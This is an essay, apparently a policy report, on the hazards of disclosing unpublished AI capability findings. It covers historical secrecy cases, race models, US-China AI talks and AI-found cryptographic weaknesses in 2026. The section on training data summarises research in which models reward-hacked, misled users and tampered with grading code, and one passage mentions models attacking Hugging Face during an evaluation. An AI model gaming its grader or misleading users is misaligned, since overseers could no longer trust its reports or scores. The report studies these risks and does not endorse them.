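Gidney's first concern was the Streisand effect, in which an attempt at secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. A public competition to improve on Google's circuit was already starting because of the paper. He also argued that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and recalled George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, a proof reveals who has the secret, and so whom to threaten. In a world with working quantum computers, Gidney wrote, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you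 alone could carry out attacks with far fewer resources. He concluded that researchers should publish openly.

The Dantzig story supports the calculation at the start of this section, but the Google case is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the key idea was already public. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a multiplication that relies on Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for finding common divisors. A quantum circuit must be able to run backwards, so it has to store some record of every choice the algorithm makes. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to keep this record small in a different problem, by storing the choices in a compact list and then replaying the list to build the answer. Khattar, Shutty and their colleagues, who included Gidney, also worked at Google. Schrottenloher says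 that his main idea comes from their paper. Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could work out the secret by reading its earlier papers, and did not expect the proofs to survive the year.

*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that Schrottenloher had also co-written an earlier design for the same attack, one that used very few qubits but an enormous number of gates. He might have reached the new circuits within a year or so even if Google had said nothing.

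The timing still suggests that the announcement mattered. The paper by Khattar and colleagues had been public for about five months without anyone publishing an application of its idea to elliptic curves, and one appeared within about two months of the announcement. Specialists could also tell from the third level of detail which problem Google must have solved, though not how. Trail of Bits observed that earlier circuits of one common type needed about 512 extra qubits to keep Euclid's algorithm reversible, and that Google's total was too low to include them.

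The public competition offers a rough comparison. It opened on 30 May and eventually drew more than a hundred participants, most of them using AI agents that searched the literature and wrote code. They knew the figures to beat and could read the paper by Khattar and colleagues. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), no agent is on record as having independently applied that paper's idea to the problem. The first entries to use it came after Schrottenloher's paper. The comparison is weak because his paper appeared only days into the contest, when few people had joined. The progress participants made once they had the method is more telling. By late July they had a circuit whose qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's. By late November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) could cite an estimate of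 about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates for the whole attack, compared with Google's figure of up to 70 million gates.

The case therefore supports a narrower claim than Gidney's. News that a solution existed, with a figure attached, probably led a capable specialist to an idea that was already in print. Once the method itself was public, far more people made far more progress. Nobody can tell from this example how long a wholly new idea would have stayed secret. A reader of Aaronson's blog mentioned a similar case from 2017, in which researchers announced an attack on a widely used cryptographic product but held back the details, and others worked them out within a week. That case has the same flaw, because the researchers had also released a tool for detecting weak keys, which gave away part of the secret.

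Gidney's reasons also don't fully support his conclusion. All three count against announcing a secret and then keeping it, so they support saying nothing as much as saying everything. He had published earlier improvements because defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, and he judged the benefits of the proofs to be negligible. Openness was also less risky in his case than it might be elsewhere, since no machine can yet run the attack. An AI finding is different because the model already exists. Anyone who obtained both the model that broke into the researcher's simulated network and her team's prompts could use them the same day. AI companies faced the same choice as Gidney, but with less time, when they warned of unspecified weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

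### Drawing an enemy's attention

The experts in the Google episode were already interested in the subject. Attention hazards concern people who are not, and the best-known example comes from al-Qaeda.

In a letter of 15 April 1999 to al-Qaeda's military commander, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done so by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. Peter Bergen quotes the letter in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, in a passage that 911plus reproduces. The letter was on one of two computers that thieves took from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Zawahiri had been that computer's main user. A Wall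 Street Journal reporter later bought both computers for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004).

That year Zawahiri started a secret programme, code-named "Yogurt", to develop them, as History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* recounts from an article in The Atlantic. So the warnings reached a man who wanted to kill large numbers of people, and he acted on them.

The letter is weaker evidence about motive. Al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction. It had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had publicly called acquiring such weapons a religious duty some months before Zawahiri wrote. Western warnings seem to have influenced which kind it pursued, which is the effect Bostrom has in mind when he describes an adversary facing a vast search among possible ways of doing harm. Zawahiri was also writing to persuade a colleague, so he may have exaggerated how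 the idea came to him. The warnings could draw al-Qaeda's leaders to a weapon but couldn't give them the knowledge of microbiology they needed, and the group never carried out a biological attack.

Zawahiri became interested in the weapons because of the claim that they were simple and the materials easy to get. Other facts about them, such as their use in the First World War, had been public for decades. Test results on AI models often include facts about how easy an attack is, such as AISI's median cost of $168 for a run against its hardened network. Legislators need such a figure because it shows how many people could afford the attack, but for the same reason it is the part of the result most likely to interest a criminal.

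### Putting a secret together from public sources

People who want to cite a finding often say that the facts are already public. A 1979 legal case shows how far that is true, and why it does little to settle whether to cite the finding.

Howard Morland, an American journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents, so he read public sources, including an encyclopedia with a drawing that hinted at the design. He also interviewed weapons scientists, sometimes using technical terms he did not yet understand to see how they reacted. When the magazine The Progressive prepared to print his article, the US Department of Energy asked a court to stop it. The department argued that some of the material probably came from classified sources, and that the law made such information secret even if Morland had worked it out himself.

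The court blocked publication for about six months. During that time, it emerged that the government had already allowed some of the facts into print, and a newspaper published a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. By going to court, the government had also told everyone that Morland was at least partly right. Experts might otherwise have ignored an article by an amateur.

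Morland showed that a determined person can combine scattered facts into something that none of the sources contains. That weakens the defence that each fact was already public. In a meeting, a speaker who brings together four published results and adds "and these fit together" may reveal more than one who cites a single unpublished score. But Morland's case also shows that a weapon can remain hard to build after its secret is published. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and that requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a magazine article can't supply. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article.

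The history of the hydrogen bomb gives reason to doubt that knowing something is possible is most of what others need to achieve it. The United States took just over seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, without knowing whether one could be built. France knew it was possible and took eight and a half years, while China, which also knew, took less than three. The countries differed in money, priorities and outside help, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the knowledge. But the knowledge wasn't enough to make France quick, even though it had excellent physicists.

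### What silence gives away

Others can also learn from silence. The standard example is nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 and physicists everywhere discussed openly for a year or more.

Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing results relevant to a chain reaction. A group in Paris refused, and reported that spring that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. In 1940 American physicists organised a committee that persuaded journals to hold back such papers. In Britain that year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of one form of uranium, where others had imagined tons, and they kept the result secret. Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls when he heard about Google's plan. Physicists already suspected that a bomb was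 possible in principle, but the secret figure implied that an aircraft could carry one.

Some of this secrecy seems to have worked. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a discouraging result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the mistake set back the German programme, but Fermi's figures would have helped it.

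In the Soviet Union the silence had the opposite effect. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals in a library for reactions to a discovery he had helped make two years before. He found none, and noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the subject in 1941, and historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter mattered.

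Flerov could draw a conclusion from the silence because physicists had published freely and then all stopped at once on one subject. A company that published hacking scores for every new model and then left them out for one would reveal something in the same way. Withholding findings under a rule that applies whatever the result reveals much less. METR follows this principle by never commenting on non-public information. Even the US government's order that CAISI stop publishing altogether revealed less about any particular model than a single missing report would have. The censors of 1940 couldn't use such a rule because they began only when there was something to hide.

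Secrecy also worked better for Fermi's measurements than for the American programme as a whole. Competent physicists could deduce from the lack of publications on graphite that something was going on, but not what graphite's properties were. Silence can protect the fourth and fifth levels of detail for years while revealing the first.

### Accounts that later models learn from

A newer concern is that what people write about AI may also affect AI models. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the public web, so a hearing transcript or a forum thread about a model's misbehaviour can become training data for its successors.

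Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. They generated one large set of documents stating that Claude often behaves this way and another stating that it never does, then trained models of several sizes on one set or the other. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behavior.

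In the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking in the tests, which included misleading users and tampering with the code that graded the model's answers. Signs that a model was reasoning about how to earn reward also rose from under 1% of cases to several per cent. The second set made reward hacking rarer than in an untreated model.

The result is less alarming than it sounds for someone deciding whether to cite a finding at a hearing. The larger set of documents ran to 150 million tokens, or about 110 million words. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but even that is far longer than any committee transcript. Standard training in helpfulness and honesty afterwards removed the increase in reward hacking. The experiment also concerned a tendency to misbehave rather than an ability. A sentence reporting that a model broke into a network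 does not teach a later model how to do it, although working materials such as transcripts and attack code might.

The risk is greater for new, non-obvious behaviour, because the web contains no other accounts of it and developers can't train against something they haven't thought of. Even then, one meeting would add very little text. But it might start a discussion that adds much more, which is a reason to describe such a finding in a closed session instead of on a public forum. A participant can also include the reassuring part of a result, such as that the model stopped the behaviour after a change in training. Judging by the second set of documents, that may even help slightly.

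### What decides the size of the effect

The cases differ so much that no single figure for the value of a hint would make sense. Part of the difference comes from the number of people able to act on it. In the opening calculation, one team that starts work has a 30% chance of success. If ten such teams start, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

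The true figure would be lower, because real teams read the same papers and get stuck in the same places. But the calculation explains why Gidney worried about publicity. A hint may not lead a single group to the solution, but giving it to a hundred capable groups is close to publishing the solution itself.

With AI, the number of people who can act on a finding depends heavily on whether the model is public. If the model is on sale, anyone with an account can try to repeat the finding. They may have to get round its safeguards, and they may lack the testers' skill in elicitation, but they know the effort is worthwhile because the capability is there. If the finding concerns an internal model, as the researcher's does, a criminal who hears about it has nothing to try it on. Only the few developers able to build something comparable, and any government or gang able to steal the model, can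 act on it. Gidney's third reason applies to the thieves, who would gain more from the developer's name than from the success rate.

The skill that a hint leaves out matters just as much. Al-Qaeda failed for lack of it, and France was slowed. Most novices in Active Site's laboratory trial failed even with an AI model to help them. Where the hard part is practical work with materials or living cells, learning that something is possible helps a beginner little. A lack of skill is less of a barrier to computer attacks, because the model can supply the skill. AISI gave its models an objective and a network, and the models carried out the attack themselves. Someone with access to such a model would not need to understand the attack, so the main barriers left are the developer's safeguards and its control over who can use the model.

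Finally, a hint does harm only for as long as the secret would otherwise have lasted. If Schrottenloher or someone else would have found the circuits by the end of 2026 anyway, Google's announcement brought the discovery forward by a few months. Findings about what AI models can do also tend to stay secret only briefly. The best public model failed every run of the researcher's test, but the next one may pass, and then anyone will be able to repeat her result without having heard of it. A finding that depends less on the general progress of models could stay unknown for much longer. If a model had found an unexpected way to make a virus spread more easily, and no laboratory was pursuing it, even naming the family of viruses might bring the discovery forward by many years.

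## What does a cited finding tell rivals, and does it make a race worse?

A rival that already has the capability learns from the researcher's sentence how it compares with a competitor, though it learns nothing about feasibility. This is a case of Bostrom's signalling hazard. Suppose the lawyer at the closed meeting works for a developer whose own internal model also breaks into simulated networks nine times in ten. The developer now knows that a competitor has caught up. If its model instead succeeds only once in ten, the developer knows it is behind.

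A developer or government that learns its position in a race may hurry and take less care to save time. Christiano's estimate of the harm from faster progress did not cover this risk, but two mathematical models of technology races do. Their results differ on when knowing about a rival does harm.

### A race that the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team therefore does not mind who wins when *e*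 is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The answer depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

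s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if that figure is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the result is

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because a strong team can afford to be careful and still expect to win.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The leader has to keep its safety low enough to make the second option pointless, so it chooses

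s = Δ / e

With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, but a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.11, so the chance of disaster is 89%.

Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. If capabilities range up to 4, the risk falls to 8% with private knowledge and 23% with public knowledge. Private knowledge is safer here because a careless team can then win only if both teams are weak. Public knowledge lets a careless team win whenever the two are close in capability, however strong they are, which happens more often.

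Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but it does not always hold in their model. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% when knowledge is private and 42% when it is public.

### What luck changes

The assumption that the higher score always wins is a strong one, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two rival states but let the weaker one win sometimes. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

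1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely the more capable side wins. When *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win. If both sides are equally careful, a state half a point ahead in capability wins 73% of the time when *m* is 2, 92% when it is 5 and more than 99% when it is 10.

Suppose both states know that they are level. A state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by about mε/4, and winning is again worth *e* × *s*. It also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two sides of the sum balance at

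s = 2 / (m × e)

up to a limit of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 2, the formula gives more than 1, so both states are completely safe. Corner-cutting buys too little to be worth the danger. At a decisiveness of 10, they choose a safety of 0.22.

When one state is ahead, the equations have no such neat solution, but a computer or a patient person can solve them. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster when both sides know the gap is:

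| Gap in capability | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 5 | Decisiveness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

In the two right-hand columns, the worst news the rivals could get is that they are level, and news that they are far apart is close to the best. Almost all of the improvement comes from the leader. At a decisiveness of 10, its safety rises from 0.22 when the states are level to 0.99 when it is a full point ahead, while the laggard's safety barely changes, from 0.22 to 0.21. The laggard keeps taking risks because it hates to lose, but it seldom wins. With less enmity, a distant laggard would also take more care.

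To judge whether openness is dangerous overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared these results with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, using an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Private knowledge was more dangerous when decisiveness was below about 6, and public knowledge was more dangerous above that. States that know they are level quickly become careful as luck matters more, because each has less to gain from taking risks. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capability adjusts much more slowly. Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge, though few developers are ignorant of their own test results.

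Openness doesn't necessarily do harm, even in a very decisive race. If the leader always wins, but enmity and the range of capabilities are the same, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public.

### Is the AI race decisive?

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real race, so officials can't look up how one compares with a value of 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how fast and how certain participants expect progress to be. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have been useless. By 1942, the American government could forecast the remaining time with some accuracy. It then spent heavily, and in 1945 went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

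By that standard, AI looked like an indecisive race in 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote then that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned against giving in to hype. In a summary of their work, they also observed that leading developers published their capabilities and still invested in safety, which the older model could not explain. Since then, progress has been much faster than those experts expected, and developers now keep their strongest models and many of their results to themselves. The conditions in which openness is harmless are now harder to find than they were three years ago.

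A finding can also change how decisive a race seems, though both race models treat decisiveness as fixed. If a company hears that a rival's training method has produced a model that breaks into hardened networks, it learns that spending on such methods gets results. That moves the rivals to the right in the table. Two evenly matched states that were completely safe at a decisiveness of 2 have a 78% chance of disaster at 10, although neither has become more capable.

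Both models are also too optimistic for AI because, in their basic form, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solved a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, and found that the risk rises because each side benefits less from its own caution. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation, which shows that testing can do harm before anyone wins a race.

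### From a capability level to a remark in a meeting

In both models, teams automatically learn each other's exact capability. Rivals learn far less from a finding cited in a governance forum. The researcher's figure of nine in ten covers one skill in one test. A developer that is behind in hacking may be ahead in biology, so its rivals could easily misjudge the race as a whole.

Rivals also learn something from her sentence about the developer whose model she tested, but that developer learns nothing about them. In the numerical case, the race calms down when the leader discovers that nobody is close behind. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind achieves little. The most calming finding would therefore be a credible one about the weaker side, presented to people who make decisions for the stronger side. Before officials told it to stop publishing, the US testing centre CAISI compared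 models from different developers. A comparison that showed a wide American lead could have weakened the argument that there is no time for precautions, while a narrow lead could have strengthened it.

Listeners also have to decide whether to believe the speaker. A developer that wants lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate how close a foreign competitor is, and one that wants public money can exaggerate its own progress. If everyone discounts such claims completely, the claims don't affect the race, but the speaker has still taken whatever risk of proliferation the finding carries. Listeners will also discount honest claims if they can't tell them from exaggerated ones. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest, such as a developer's admission that a competitor's safeguards worked better than its own, is easier to believe.

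Overreacting to a claim can do more damage than disbelieving it. With a decisiveness of 10, a leader that is a full point ahead cuts its safety from 0.99 to 0.22 if a false claim persuades it that its rival has caught up. The leader was almost certain to win anyway, so the only effect is to raise the chance of disaster from 9% to 78%.

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up a race they seemed to have lost. Instead, the United States built faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

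That is plausible for the years before 1961 but not for the years after. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it had discovered its lead. A state that learns it is far ahead may want to stay ahead for reasons of prestige or domestic politics, which neither race model includes.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was credible, unlike the boast, because anyone could track a satellite. President Eisenhower had treated the American satellite programme as a low priority. After the launch he sped it up, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of close rivals who raced harder once they could see each other's capabilities. They contrast it with South Africa, which assembled nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 and did not set off a race with its rivals. They chose both examples to fit the theory,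 so the examples don't test it, and in their summary they advise readers not to rely too much on any single model.

Anyone who cites an unpublished AI result faces a version of Khrushchev's problem. A claim without supporting details is easy to doubt and easy to exaggerate. To check it, a rival would need the method and working materials, which would also help the rival catch up. A convincing demonstration also reveals who has the capability, as Gidney warned about his quantum circuits.

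### What rival states can tell each other

The difficulty is greatest in talks between rival governments. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. For instance, Boeing and Airbus compete but work together on safety standards.

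Such areas include carefully defined risk thresholds, certain risk evaluations, standards for managing risk and ways of verifying claims. A company or country may also want to warn others that a new system could help criminals around the world, so that they can prepare. But the *Singapore Consensus* treats methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive. On the scale of five levels of detail, the line falls roughly between the third level (the size of the effect) and the fourth (the method).

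Criminals are the easy example, because both governments want to stop them. But an intelligence agency might want a model that breaks into well-defended networks. An American delegate cannot warn the Chinese delegation about the shared danger of such a model without also telling it about a possible weapon.

Some evaluations are sensitive even without their results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to a rival. Testers need to know a good deal about a weapon to write hard questions about it or mark the answers. Discussing evaluations with a rival can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on the evaluation.

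### The American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026

The two governments had tried before. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel ended after the US presidency changed hands.

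Evidence of a dangerous capability helped to revive the talks. Officials said that the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and the two began to discuss an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing that May. Neither race model includes this response, because the teams in them can only choose how careful to be and cannot negotiate. The episode doesn't show that either country slowed down. Anthropic had also announced Mythos itself, so nobody had to reveal a secret to prompt the talks.

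In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI during trade talks, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China also announced both, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But neither government defined an incident or said which agency would operate the channel, VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted. They also had not settled what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

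In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

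The researcher's finding would not qualify under any of these definitions, because the channel is for reporting events and her finding is a measurement. Her model broke into a simulated network, and nobody outside the test was harmed.

The US-China AI dialogue is a more natural place for it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that might reach people outside any government. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

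Test results may be safer to share than testing practice. A rival that hears only a result, such as "one of our models has passed this threshold", learns where the other side stands but not how to reach the same level. Advice on how to run a fair comparison also gives little away, but the Singapore participants thought that advice on how to bring out a model's full abilities might be sensitive, because a government could use it to get more hacking skill out of its own models.

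Politicians may settle the matter before technical experts do. VietNamNet reports that in September Trump ruled out sharing American advances, saying that a country so far ahead does not want to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, and if the race is as decisive as both governments seem to think, an unpublished result showing China how narrow the lead is would be among the more dangerous things an American delegate could mention.

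The two presidents discussed principles when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Such a promise is easy to make and hard to check because it reveals nothing about what either country's models can do.

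## What happened when AI companies reported weaknesses in encryption without saying which?

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a rumour began to spread that American AI companies could break some of the encryption that protects the internet. Over the next two weeks, the public learned that the companies had two sets of findings. One concerned lattice cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published those results on 30 November, and outside cryptographers reviewed them. The other concerned cryptography now used across the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic reported those weaknesses to the US government and withheld them from the public. Much of the anger and confusion came from people who mistook one set for the other.

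Both sets concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets either prove its identity with a digital signature. Its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST published replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for producing signatures, are based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

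The move to these replacements began before any rumour. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that in June 2026 the White House set deadlines for federal agencies. In their most important systems, agencies must replace the way they establish keys by the end of 2030 and replace signatures by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 for most other systems.

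### A rumour outruns its source

On 24 November Scott Aaronson, who in the spring had doubted that Google's quantum circuits would stay secret, commented on his blog about rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. He had heard many such rumours but didn't know whether to believe them. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

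Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) describes the full post Aaronson published the next day. He was "virtually certain", based on several sources he trusted, that the companies had results that would break some of the cryptography now in use, but he was much less confident about what the results were. He said in a later note that what he was nearly sure of fell far short of a fast factoring method.

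That is the first level of detail (existence) and a small part of the second (domain). Readers filled in the rest with rumours. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reported that Charles Guillemet, technology chief of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency storage devices, said he had heard of three breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a lattice problem. Together, these cover most of the public-key cryptography in use or planned. The rumours were easier to believe because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in theoretical computer science.

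On 27 November Aaronson said he now had specific information that a major theoretical result was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use. He had no such information about the more alarming rumours, but felt he had to take them seriously. Infobae reports that he later complained about posts on X that exaggerated his words.

Two people who knew more then revealed some of what they knew. On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the site mentioned preparations for a significant incident involving cryptography. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was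 not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By then people were already guessing what kind of incident would need such a panel.

The same day Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper and posted a hash of its title. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that nobody can turn back into the text. People use hashes to show later that they knew something earlier. But anyone can hash a guess at the text and see whether the strings match, so a careful person first adds some random characters, known as salt. Hoskinson added none, and by 7:10 the next morning somebody had recovered the title, according to a timeline by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Hoskinson had meant to prove only that he knew something,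 but the title named the type of lattice and gave a measure of the attack's speed, so he had released the second level of detail and part of the third.

### The results that Anthropic published

Anthropic released four papers that Monday evening. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that unreleased Claude models had found the results and that Anthropic had shown them to several future members of CIRG on 16 November. Anthropic had also sent drafts to the US government. The papers contained methods and proofs, so Anthropic reached at least the fourth level for lattices.

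The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA in quasi-polynomial time. As the problem gets bigger, the work grows far more slowly than it does for the best earlier methods, but this doesn't show which method is faster at the sizes people use. Suppose, with made-up formulas, that the old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At a size of 256, the old attack needs 2⁶⁴ steps and the new one needs 2⁵¹². At a size of 65,536, the old attack needs 2^16,384 steps and the new one needs 2^4,096, which is still far too many to run, so the new attack would be a large advance in theory with no practical use.

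CIRG called the number of operations the new attack needs "galactic", because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The design of the standards also helps. The attack gains its advantage as the block size *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by using more blocks.

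CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether improvements would ever make it efficient enough to matter. It advised organisations to continue the migration, choose the highest security level they could manage, and combine methods based on different mathematics. Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, while its three other papers raised its confidence in a slower type with less mathematical structure.

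The group also asked AI companies to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. Cryptographers trust a system because skilled people have attacked it and failed, but most failed attacks are never published. Such a list would be useful and mostly harmless, as long as no system the company is known to have tested is missing from it.

### A warning without a subject

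Two days later, on Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said AI companies had told it of previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. It called on the operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their migration immediately. An official confirmed that the warning was about a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice results but would not name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

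The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, it baffled many readers by saying, in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

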